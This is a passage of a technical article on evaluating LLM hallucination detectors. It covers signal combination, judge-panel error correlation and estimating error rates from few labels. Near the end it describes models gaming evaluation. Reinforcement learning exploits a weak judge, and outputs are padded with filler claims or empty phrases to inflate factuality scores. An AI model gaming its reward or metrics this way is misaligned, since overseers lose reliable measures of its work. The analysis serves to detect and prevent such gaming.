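Choosing the best single signal from the test results overstates how well single signals perform. For example, if 20 signals all have a true AUROC of 0.80 and their measured values vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.02 (invented figures), the highest score will be about 0.84 on average. Trying several combining rules and reporting the best one overstates the combination's performance in the same way. Choosing both the signal and the rule on the tuning labels, then testing each once, avoids this bias.

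The single signal should also get the same labels and compute as the combination. If the combination uses 200 labels, the evaluator can use the same 200 to calibrate the single signal and set its threshold. If the combination needs ten extra answers and a judge, a fair comparison might be a larger judge or the same judge run several times.

Finally, the evaluator should report a confidence interval for the difference in AUROC between the combined score and the best single signal. In a paired bootstrap, the evaluator samples the test answers with replacement, computes both AUROCs on that sample and records the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded differences gives the interval. Both AUROCs are computed on the same answers because a hard sample lowers both, so it affects their difference less.

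Small test sets make the gain from combining signals very hard to measure. The refund assistant's evaluator kept 74 labelled answers for the final check, of which about 11 would be hallucinated. An AUROC of 0.85 measured on that set has a margin of error of roughly 0.15 either way. The paired difference between the combined score and the best single signal would be more precise, but probably not enough to detect a gain of 0.03. Cross-validation helps because it allows every labelled answer to be used for testing.

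### Four models and nine datasets

The August 2026 study by Chauhan and colleagues, which supplied the label counts in the previous section, meets most of these conditions. Its four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) produced three kinds of output:

- short answers to five sets of 1,000 questions, covering maths, general facts and reading comprehension
- Python code for 1,052 programming problems from two sets
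- paragraphs about 500 rivers and 84 edible mushrooms, which the researchers split into single claims

Pooling the two programming sets left eight test sets for each model and 32 settings in all. The signals included token probabilities, agreement between the original answer and ten more, and the model's assessment of its own answer. None of them compared an output with a source.

For each setting, the researchers randomly split the data 25 times into 70% for fitting and 30% for testing. They compared the combinations with whichever single signal did best on the test data, which favours the single signal. The best combination still had the higher AUROC in 30 of the 32 settings.

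That count has a bias of its own, because it uses the best of four combining rules in each setting. Anyone using the method would have to pick a rule in advance. The published AUROCs, rounded to two decimals, allow a count for each rule:

| Combining rule | Better than the best single signal | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 25 | 5 | 2 |
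| Random forest | 24 | 5 | 3 |
| Gradient boosting | 19 | 6 | 7 |

Logistic regression's 25 wins are stronger evidence than the headline 30, since here only the single signal benefits from hindsight.

The gains were mostly small. Even with the best combining rule for each setting, half of the 32 gains were 0.02 or less, and the largest was 0.07, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of maths problems. The published intervals for short answers are mostly 0.01 or 0.02 either way, but they probably understate the uncertainty because all 25 splits reuse the same answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 93% of the HotpotQA questions right, so each test portion of 300 contained only about 21 hallucinated answers. Two results for this model and dataset are also inconsistent, because the best signal of any kind scored 0.818, below the 0.828 for the best signal that needs no token probabilities. A difference of 0.01 in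 a single setting therefore means little, and the case for combining depends on how often the small gains recur.

The labels look sound for short answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded these against reference answers, and two of the researchers checked 400 of them without seeing its grades. Gemini's agreement with each researcher (kappa of 0.97 and 0.93) was about the same as their agreement with each other (0.95). Test cases determined whether the code was correct. For the paragraphs, Gemini compared each claim with Wikipedia, and the human check did not cover those labels.

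### Choosing between logistic regression and tree models

Chauhan and colleagues prefer logistic regression because it did well on all three kinds of output and needs relatively few labels, although on some datasets it kept improving up to 400–500 labels. An evaluator would need to do much of this labelling anyway to find out which single signal is best.

On the river paragraphs, logistic regression and the weighted average levelled off with 10–20% of the data. Ten per cent is only 50 paragraphs, but at about 32 claims each, that still means labelling about 1,600 claims.

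Random forests sometimes did clearly better than simpler rules for combining signals. On one set of maths problems answered by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the forest scored 0.90, compared with 0.86 for the best single signal, 0.85 for logistic regression and 0.80 for the weighted average. Both simpler rules therefore did worse than the best signal alone. On reading comprehension with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the forest scored 0.74 and logistic regression 0.69. One plausible explanation is that, in these cases, what one signal indicated depended on the value of another.

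The flexibility of tree models hurts their performance when there are few hallucinations to learn from. GPT-4o answered 93% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, which left about 49 hallucinated answers among the 700 used for fitting. On this data, gradient boosting scored 0.69, below the best single signal at 0.74, while logistic regression scored 0.77. With only 30 labelled hallucinations, the refund assistant's evaluator should start with logistic regression.

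Calibration also depends on the rule used to combine the signals. The best combinations were well calibrated, but the weighted average often wasn't. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, its expected calibration error was 0.42 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.41 for GPT-4o-mini. Logistic regression reduced these errors to 0.08 and 0.03.

### Which signals the gain depends on

Chauhan and colleagues repeated the short-answer tests with restricted sets of signals. The table shows their results, averaged over the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

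| Signals available | Best single signal | Best combination | Combination wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities from one answer | 0.72 | 0.73 | 11 of 20 |
| Text only, mainly agreement between repeated answers | 0.76 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| All signals | 0.79 | 0.82 | 18 of 20 |

Combining token-probability signals with each other barely improved on the best single one, because all six summarize the same list of numbers. How well they worked also depended on the model. On SimpleQA, the best of them scored 0.84 for GPT-4o but 0.54, close to guessing, for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

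Sampling-based signals combined much better. They compare answers by exact wording, meaning and contradiction, and these comparisons can disagree in informative ways. The researchers conclude that a text-only combination is nearly as effective as the full one. That seems overstated, because the 19 wins are over other text-only signals. The full combination scored 0.03 higher on average, a difference as large as the gain from combining. Against the best single signal of any kind, the text-only combination won in 10 of the 20 cases, tied in one and lost in nine.

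P(True), the probability the model assigns to the word "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct, probably accounts for much of the missing accuracy. It was the strongest single signal on several datasets, but computing it requires token probabilities. An evaluator who can get them should compute P(True) before computing five versions of perplexity.

### Using a fitted combination on new data

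Chauhan and colleagues also fitted combinations on one dataset and tested them on a related one, for example fitting on rivers and testing on mushrooms. The transferred combination beat the best single signal in 23 of 28 settings, tied in two and lost in three. Its AUROC was never more than 0.03 below that of a combination fitted to the new dataset. This is encouraging because the single signal was again chosen for doing best on the new test data, which gave it an advantage.

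However, AUROC measures only ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 93% of HotpotQA questions correctly but only 31% of SimpleQA questions. A logistic regression fitted to HotpotQA answers would probably greatly overestimate the chance that SimpleQA answers are correct, even if it ranked them well.

Thresholds have the same problem. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) set thresholds to catch a chosen share of hallucinations, then measured how far the actual share was from that target. They tested single signals on trivia answers from Llama-3-8B. P(True) missed its target by an average of 3.5 percentage points when the threshold was set on other trivia questions, and by 25.5 points when it was set on arithmetic problems. The average miss for semantic entropy rose only from 3.5 to 7.3 points, so thresholds transfer much better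 for some signals than for others. A combination of unstable signals would presumably also need a new threshold when the type of question changes.

The transfer tests covered only related datasets and kept the same model throughout. Chauhan and colleagues did not test whether a combination fitted on maths questions works on factual ones, or whether one fitted on GPT-4o's answers works on Gemini's. They also did not test any open-weight models. A company that replaces its model should therefore label a fresh sample and not assume that the old combination still works.

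### A smaller test with 100 labels

Bakman and colleagues also tested combinations of up to 19 signals, using 100 labelled answers to put the signals on one scale and fit their weights. They measured performance with the prediction rejection ratio, which is based on how accurate the remaining answers are as the evaluator discards the most doubtful ones. A score of 0 means the method is no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 is perfect. The questions came from TriviaQA (trivia) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). Newer models have since replaced both models that answered them.

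| Method | Trivia, Llama-3-8B | Trivia, GPT-4o-mini | Arithmetic, Llama-3-8B | Arithmetic, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single signal | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Average of raw scores | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Average of standardised scores | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Linear model on calibrated scores | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Vote | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Single decision tree | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

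Averaging raw scores did worse than the best single signal in every column because the signals had different scales. Standardising them (subtracting each signal's mean and dividing by its standard deviation) needs no labels and recovered most of the loss. The standardised average was excellent in one column but well below the best signal in another. The linear model was more consistent, winning three columns and tying the fourth.

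The decision tree did far worse than Chauhan and colleagues' tree models. A single tree fitted to 100 answers can change completely if a few of those answers change. Averaging many trees in a forest removes much of this instability. Chauhan and colleagues also had more labels and used cross-validation to limit each tree's depth.

Bakman and colleagues also tested the signals without two small classifiers that had been trained on labelled questions and answers. Removing them lowered the best single-signal score for Llama-3-8B from 0.78 to 0.68 on trivia and from 0.72 to 0.59 on arithmetic. In three of the four columns, the best signal from the full set beat every combination of the 17 untrained signals. The comparison is uneven because the classifiers had their own labelled training data. Still, it suggests that someone with plenty of labels should consider training a better detector before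 fitting weights to weak ones.

### Earlier evidence

Learned combinations of signals are older than chatbots. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) combined a question-answering check with an entailment model to judge whether news summaries were faithful. The method reduces the scores for all the questions about a summary to one number and the entailment scores for its sentences to another, then learns how much weight to give each. Both signals compare the output with its source, unlike those in the two studies above.

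On six datasets, the combination had an average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.5%, compared with 77.8% for the question-answering check alone and 75.7% for the best entailment model. Fabbri and colleagues also gave each signal the same human labels on its own, an important control that many later studies lack. Neither signal improved, so the labels alone don't explain the gain.

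The combined metric had to learn its weights separately for each dataset, because training on all six together brought no improvement. It beat the question-answering check on four datasets and lost on two, but it beat each dataset's best single method on only two. Improving the question-answering check helped much more than combining it with entailment. Redesigning the check's steps added nearly ten points over QuestEval, the previous best check of this kind, which scored 68.2%, while adding entailment contributed fewer than two.

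Forbes, Katlana and Ortiz (2023), in *Metric Ensembles for Hallucination Detection*, tried the simpler approach of averaging 13 metrics, giving less weight to near-duplicates. On 238 short biographies written by GPT-3, the average correlated at 0.82 with human ratings, better than the best conventional metric (0.75) but worse than GPT-4 used alone as a judge (0.89).

Some arithmetic explains why the average lost. Suppose each of *N* signals equals the true score plus an error with variance *σ<sub>i</sub>*², and the errors average zero and are uncorrelated. The error variance of the plain average is then:

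$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma_i^2$$

Averaging *N* signals with uncorrelated errors and equal variance divides the variance by *N*. But if one good signal has a variance of 1 and two poor ones have 9 each (invented figures), the average has a variance of 19/9, or about 2.1, more than twice that of the good signal alone. Weighting each signal by the inverse of its variance would reduce this to 0.82, slightly better than the good signal. Forbes and colleagues give two conditions for a plain average to help: the errors must be mostly uncorrelated and similar in size. GPT-4 was too far ahead of the other metrics to meet the second condition.

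Averaging seven runs of GPT-4 at different temperatures raised the correlation to 0.901, from 0.895 for the best single run. Without a confidence interval, a difference of 0.006 on 238 biographies is too small to rely on.

Combinations also did well in SHROOM, a 2024 competition in which 42 teams tried to detect hallucinations in machine translations, paraphrases and dictionary definitions. Teams had no access to the model that wrote the outputs on one track, but did on the other. Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (2024), in *SemEval-2024 Task 6*, report that the organisers' baseline, a small Mistral model used as a judge, labelled 69.7% of outputs correctly on the first track and 74.5% on the second, while the winners scored 84.7% and 81.3%. Mehta, Hoblitzell and colleagues (2024), in *Halu-NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, came first and second on the two tracks, respectively, with a random forest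 that combined several language models. Arzt, Azarbeik and colleagues (2024), in *TU Wien at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, came eighth and third with a mixture of voting, merged probabilities and regression.

These rankings are weak evidence that combining signals helps, because they compare whole systems with each other rather than each system with its own best component. The winner of the second track relied on fine-tuning, and one team that combined several language models scored 46.1%, worse than guessing. Teams could also submit up to 50 sets of predictions, and those that submitted more tended to rank higher. Mickus and colleagues point out that chance alone could produce this pattern, since the ranking used each team's best result.

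The labels also limited the scores. Five people labelled each output, and they split three to two on about 30% of the outputs. A system that got all the clearer cases right and guessed on the rest would score about 85%, almost exactly the winning score.

### Reasoning models

A model's written reasoning provides further signals. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a small DeepSeek model was asked in which city a company founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters. The model answered New York in three of four attempts, so its answers looked fairly consistent. But it named a different company each time in its reasoning, and the answer was a hallucination.

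Their method, RACE, first uses a small trained model to cut the reasoning down to the steps that lead to the answer. It then adds four scores, all with equal weight:

1. how much the final answers vary between attempts
2. how poorly the main attempt's reasoning predicts the answers from the other attempts
3. how often the other attempts' reasoning contradicts its steps
4. the share of names in the full reasoning that disappear from the shortened version, as a sign of speculation

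Wang and colleagues tested seven reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-14B, all since replaced, on four sets of questions. In 27 of the 28 pairings of model and question set, RACE had a higher AUROC than every existing method they tried. The exception was QwQ-32B on SQuAD, where semantic entropy scored 0.80 and RACE 0.77.

Most of this advantage seems to come from looking at the reasoning rather than from combining scores. For all five models with separate results for each score on HotpotQA, the third score alone came within about 0.03 of the full method and beat the score based on variation in the answers.

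Fitted weights did better than equal weights. The researchers fitted weights to the first fifth of the data for two models on two datasets and tested them on the rest. AUROC rose by 0.03 and 0.05 on one dataset but by about 0.01 or less on the other. The best weights differed between datasets even for the same model, as they had in QAFactEval.

### When one signal is enough

Using a single signal makes sense when it performs much better than the others, as the entailment model did in Cherif's comparison, and there are too few labels to fit weights. Fitted weights could give the weaker signals almost no influence, but then there would be little reason to compute those signals.

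Sometimes one signal already contains most of what the others could add. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on HotpotQA, RACE's third score alone had an AUROC of 0.798, and the full method had 0.797. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on BigMath, one of the maths sets in Chauhan and colleagues' study, P(True) scored 0.86 and the best combination 0.85, even with 700 labelled answers for fitting. When Bakman and colleagues used only untrained signals on GPT-4o-mini's arithmetic, none of their 17 combining rules beat the best single signal. None of these losses is large, so the main drawback of combining was the wasted effort.

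Signals of the same type are also poor candidates for combining, as the token-probability results show. Panels of similar judges can have the same problem.

For the refund assistant, an evaluator could begin with an entailment model or a capable judge that compares each answer with the policy. Consistency and similarity missed the wrong refund period and may add nothing on other answers either. To test this, the evaluator can fit a logistic regression to all three signals, cross-validate it on the labelled answers, and check the paired interval for the difference between the combined model and the single check. If the interval includes zero, the labels are not enough to show that the extra signals help, and the single check takes less compute and is easier to explain to the people who review its flags.

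## When signals share errors or hide them

Combining signals can correct an error only if enough of the other signals get that item right. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20 of 100 answers and the majority decides. If no two judges are wrong on the same answer, the majority is always right. If all three are wrong on the same 20, the majority is too, and the second and third judges add nothing. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about ten answers.

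### The effective number of votes

The correlation between two judges' errors measures how much those errors overlap. It is calculated from two lists, one per judge, with a 1 for each item the judge got wrong and a 0 for each item it got right. Two judges that are each wrong on 30% of items would both be wrong on 9% of items if their errors were independent, and on about 17% if the correlation were 0.391.

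Suppose the errors of *k* judges each have variance *σ*² and their average pairwise correlation is *ρ̄*. The variance of their sum contains *k* terms of *σ*² and *k*(*k* − 1) terms of *ρ̄σ*². Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the average:

$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{k} \left[ 1 + (k-1)\bar{\rho} \right]$$

The average of *n* independent errors would have a variance of *σ*²/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the effective number of votes:

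$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation barely helps. A hundred would be worth about 2.5 votes, and no number of judges could exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

### Kohli's nine-judge panel

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The judges were nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Newer models have overtaken all nine. Kohli gave them 1,000 items from each of three datasets. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The judges performed the same task as an entailment model on MNLI and SNLI, and chose between two possible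 explanations on AlphaNLI.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel majority | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which judges with the same error rates vote independently. The real panel fell far short of the simulated one. It beat the best single judge by two items on MNLI and did clearly worse than that judge on the other datasets. Kohli picked the best judge using the same labels, which favours that judge, but a gap of 6.5 points on 1,000 items is too large to be due to chance.

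Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they would have been from independent judges. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with the more than 99.9% expected under independence. Some of the shared errors may be judgement calls, since 36 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong were in the third of the dataset where people disagreed most. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

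Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94. Using models from different companies did not guarantee independence either, since the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60.

Kohli then tried more elaborate ways of combining the votes. The Dawid-Skene model and weights based on each judge's accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the independent prediction. On MNLI, Dawid-Skene did worse than the plain vote (70.7%). Weights based on the error correlations helped on a fourth dataset, RewardBench, but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

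Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation is too strong, because using only the best judge is also a weighting, and it would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI. Weights proportional to accuracy hardly distinguish a judge that is right 84% of the time from one that is right 75%. An evaluator with enough labels should therefore let the weights of poor judges fall to zero.

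Panels of people did better. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on these datasets. The estimate is rough because it treats the labellers as interchangeable and draws the panel's labels from the same set that defines the right answer.

The task was entailment, which resembles checking one claim against a source, but Kohli did not test hallucination detection itself.

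### False claims and newer judges

Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, tested judges directly on false claims, which they made by changing a number in 300 true claims and a name in another 300. Three small older models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, judged the claims without a source. The correlation between their misses was 0.40 for numbers and 0.37 for names, close to Kohli's figure. All three judges accepted the same false number 3.1 times as often as independent judges would have, and the same false name 18.1 times as often. The second ratio is so high partly because independent judges would rarely all miss the same name.

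When the same three judges saw a trusted reference, they never unanimously accepted a false claim. This is a best case, since a real search often returns weaker evidence. Still, the result suggests that giving the existing judges a source helps more than adding another judge without one.

More accurate judges can share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs from RewardBench. Each judge was right on 91–93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent votes. Five small open models counted as 2.8. Yet the majority vote of the three strong judges was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the five small models. The effective number of votes measures only independence, so a higher number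 doesn't mean that a panel is more accurate.

Mistakes in the benchmark's labels may explain part of the high correlation. If 3% of the labels are wrong and the judges err independently on 5% of items, accurate judges would all appear to fail on the mislabelled items, which alone would produce a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the labels at random and found little effect on the correlation among ten weaker judges. But those judges were wrong on about 37% of items, so bad labels accounted for a much smaller share of their apparent errors.

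Adding the five small models to a panel of six stronger ones made the judges more independent, doubling the panel's effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. On RewardBench, however, the majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three strong judges alone.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, extended Kohli's test to 32 judges and found that they provided only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. Replacing one or two of the most accurate judges in a small panel with weaker but less redundant ones could raise accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Some of this gain is probably due to chance, because they searched thousands of panels and measured the gain on the same items they used for the search.

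### The case for panels

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They compared a panel of three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, mainly with GPT-4. All four models are long out of date. The judges checked whether answers to factual questions matched a reference, and the table shows their kappa with human labels.

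| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.749 (Haiku) | 0.902 (Command R) | 0.873 (Haiku) |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets and cost about one-seventh as much. However, it barely beat its own best member on two datasets and did slightly worse on the third. GPT-4 also had a poor prompt. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions to 0.725.

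These results are consistent with Kohli's because the two studies used different baselines. A panel is a reasonable choice for an evaluator who has no labels and can't tell which judge is best. In Verga and colleagues' study, the best judge varied across datasets, while the panel was always first or second. The panel also reduced favouritism. Its scores deviated from human scores by more consistent amounts across models than any single judge's did.

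Evidence from hallucination detection is mixed too. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which introduced FaithJudge, compared three judges with their majority vote. The vote sometimes did better, but o3-mini-high alone beat it on one set of document-based questions. FaithJudge uses a single judge to save compute.

### How FACTS Grounding averages its judges

FACTS Grounding is a Google benchmark that tests whether long answers are faithful to a supplied document. The first version averaged the scores of three judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* that these models scored their own answers 3.23% higher on average than other models' answers, which is a reason to average across judges when they are also among the models being tested.

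The current version of the benchmark uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges, though their developers have since replaced both with newer models. Each judge marks a response as inaccurate if at least one claim lacks support, and the benchmark averages the shares of responses that the two judges accept. Averaging reduces the effect of favouritism, but it can't remove an error that both judges make. Google and OpenAI models also have a judge from their own family, while Anthropic and xAI models do not.

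Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, checked each judge against human ratings of 320 responses. The published precision and recall imply these counts:

| Judge | Unfaithful responses flagged (of 68) | Faithful responses wrongly flagged (of 252) | Share of all responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 36% |

People considered 21% of the responses unfaithful, while the two judges flagged 30% on average. Gemini came close to the human rate only because its false alarms roughly balanced its misses. The benchmark may still rank models usefully, but its score is a poor estimate of how often a model is unfaithful. The check also treats the judges separately, so it doesn't show how many of the 68 both missed.

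### Errors that a model repeats

A consistency score measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same question agree. When the model repeats a mistake, even a hundred answers may provide little more evidence than one.

Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, measured how often an old model, GPT-3's text-davinci-003, repeats its wrong answers. They asked it about 2,000 factual questions, then asked them again with openings such as "It must be" or "I am not sure but it could be". The model repeated 83–90% of its correct answers and 33–48% of its wrong ones, depending on the dataset and the opening. Consistency was informative, but a check that accepted every repeated answer would have missed at least a third of the errors.

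*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that larger models make fewer inconsistent errors, while the number of errors they repeat every time stays the same or rises. Suppose a small model makes 100 errors and repeats 40 of them every time, while a larger one makes 60 and also repeats 40 (invented figures). A consistency score could catch at most 60 of the small model's 100 errors (60%) and 20 of the larger model's 60 (33%). The paper's finding supports the explanation suggested earlier for why SelfCheckGPT worked less well on a 70B Llama model than on an 8B one.

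All four types of detector in the study performed poorly on repeated errors, so adding another signal from the same model may not help. The errors often differed between models, which is a reason to check with a second model.

### What a single score hides

In the refund example, high similarity and consistency scores cancelled the warning from the question-answering check. The same thing can happen to a whole system's score. The FACTS leaderboard averages four tests, and two older models ended up almost level:

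| Test (% accurate) | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to a document | 45.6 | 69.9 |
| Questions about images | 40.1 | 41.0 |
| Facts from memory | 51.5 | 30.7 |
| Questions with web search | 64.6 | 60.0 |
| Average | 50.5 | 50.4 |

A company whose assistant answers from internal documents would have had good reason to choose Gemini 2.5 Flash, although GPT-4.1 was much better at recalling facts. The average combines faithfulness and factual correctness, so it hides how the models differ on each.

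Even on a single test, models with similar accuracy can give wrong answers at very different rates. On the memory test, Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and Grok 4 Fast 15.7%. But GPT-5 mini declined to answer 67.6% of the questions, compared with 14.4% for Grok 4 Fast, so GPT-5 mini answered roughly 16% of the questions incorrectly and Grok 4 Fast roughly 70%.

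A judge can also confuse faithfulness to the document with factual truth without the evaluator noticing. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) gave GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, documents altered to contradict well-known facts. A faithfulness judge should rate a summary that the document supports above one that it doesn't, even when the supported summary is false and the other is true. GPT-4o-mini got this order wrong in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the documents were accurate. The error is uncommon, but it matters for a company whose policies differ from the usual ones.

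### Optimising against the score

A score becomes less trustworthy once developers use it as a target. Ramprasad and Wallace raised some scores without improving the summaries by adding empty text, such as the phrase "the document discusses" or a statement that the summary agreed with the document. Scores from an entailment-based metric and three specialised models rose by about 0.10 to 0.15, similar to the gain from correcting real errors. In one example, chosen because the increase was large, a summary's score rose from 0.33 to 0.76. The GPT-4o-mini judge's scores barely changed. A combined score that gave most of its weight to the other metrics would still be easy to inflate.

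Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce outputs that earn a high reward, so it can find such weaknesses without anyone looking for them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking the answers. GPT-4o-mini's scores rose sharply, while scores from a separate panel of models improved much less and then levelled off. A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, narrowed the gap but did not close it. The true gap could be larger, because the panel may share some of the training judge's errors.

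Combining several goals in the reward does not necessarily prevent this. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses this reward for an answer with *T* claims, of which *F* are supported:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \, \mathbf{1}[\text{better than a reference answer}]$$

The first term rewards precision, and the second rewards detail so that the model can't score well just by saying very little. Suppose an answer has ten claims and two are false. Adding ten true but pointless claims raises the first term from 0.73 to 0.86 and the logarithm in the second from 2.2 to 2.9, even though both false claims remain. Only the third term, in which a model judge compares the answer with another one, can discourage this padding.

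*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found this kind of padding in practice. About two-fifths of long answers contained filler claims, and one method's reward rose with the number of such claims because its factuality term outweighed its relevance term. Another method's reward favoured shorter answers. When the study scored every method's answers with every method's reward, the resulting scores conflicted with each other and with the benchmarks.

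### Vetoes, component scores and error correlation

A veto stops a strong score from cancelling a serious warning. FACTS Grounding has one for evasive answers. If someone asks why revenue fell and the model's only answer is that the company "faced challenges", the answer is faithful but useless, and the benchmark counts it as inaccurate. In the first version, this rule lowered scores by 1–5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a paper on a medical model, applies a related idea in training by making the penalty for false claims depend on how well the answer performs the medical task.

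For the refund assistant, the evaluator could flag every answer that scores 0.4 or lower on the question-answering check, whatever its other scores. In the 200 labelled answers, this veto would catch 9 of the 30 hallucinations and wrongly flag 6 of the 170 sound answers. Like the minimum rule, a veto suits only signals whose low scores are rarely wrong.

Reporting the components makes gaming and cancellation easier to spot. An evaluator can list, next to the combined score, each signal's average, the number of claims per answer and the share of questions the model declined. Readers can then see whether the combined score rose only because answers became longer or vaguer. Developers who train against a score also need a test they don't use in training, ideally with new human labels.

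Error correlation is easy to calculate from labelled answers. Zhou and Lin use only the false items, because a hallucination gets through when every signal misses it. Suppose two signals each miss 12 of the refund assistant's 30 labelled hallucinations. If their errors were independent, they would share about five misses. If they share ten, the correlation is 0.72, and the second signal adds little protection. With only 30 hallucinations, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 0.85. Kohli's estimates, which used all items, stabilized after 200–300 of them.

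Kohli recommends caution if the effective number of votes is less than half the number of judges, but this rule is unfair to large panels. In Hossain and colleagues' study, three Gemini judges with 1.6 effective votes would pass, while the mixed panel of 11 would fail with 3.8, even though it was more accurate. Reporting the effective number of votes, along with the accuracy of the panel and of its best member, is more useful.

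Correlation also affects significance tests. Ten judges who each assess 100 items produce 1,000 votes, but those votes are not independent. Hossain and colleagues found that treating them as independent produced a significant difference in 79% of samples on one set of questions, compared with 52% when each item counted once.

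## Estimating a hallucination rate from few human labels

The refund assistant's evaluator has a flag for each of 2,000 answers and human labels for a random 200 of them. The flag marks 22% of the 1,800 unlabelled answers, while people found hallucinations in 15% of the labelled ones. The flag makes systematic errors, and with only 200 human labels, the 15% could easily be off by several points. Three formulas that combine the flag with the labels give estimates between 15.7% and 17.1%, but only one of them is more precise than the human labels alone.

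The calculations treat the human labels as correct. They also assume that nobody used these 200 labels to build the flag.

### Why the share of flagged answers is biased

The flagged share differs from the true rate because false alarms add to it and misses subtract from it. With a true rate of 15%, a specificity of 90% and a sensitivity of 80%, false alarms add 8.5 percentage points and misses remove 3, so the flagged share is 5.5 points too high on average.

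The direction of the bias depends on the true hallucination rate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* explains. For this flag, false alarms and missed hallucinations cancel when a third of the answers are hallucinated. Below that rate the flagged share is too high, and above it the share is too low. If the assistant's hallucination rate fell from 50% to 5%, the flagged share would fall only from 45% to 13.5%, showing a 31.5-point improvement instead of the actual 45 points.

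The usual 95% confidence interval for the flagged share runs from 20.1% to 23.9%. Automatically checking 180,000 answers would narrow the interval, but it would still be centered on the wrong number. In the same paper's simulations, which used 1,000 answers per run, such intervals almost never contained the true value except near the point where the errors cancel.

High agreement with people doesn't rule out a large bias either. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge that agrees with people on 90% of items can be off by up to 10 points in either direction, because its errors may all be of the same kind. The refund flag agrees with people on 88.5% of answers, so agreement alone would allow a bias of up to 11.5 points. To guarantee that it ranks two systems correctly when they differ by two points, a judge would need more than 99%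 agreement on both.

### Three corrections

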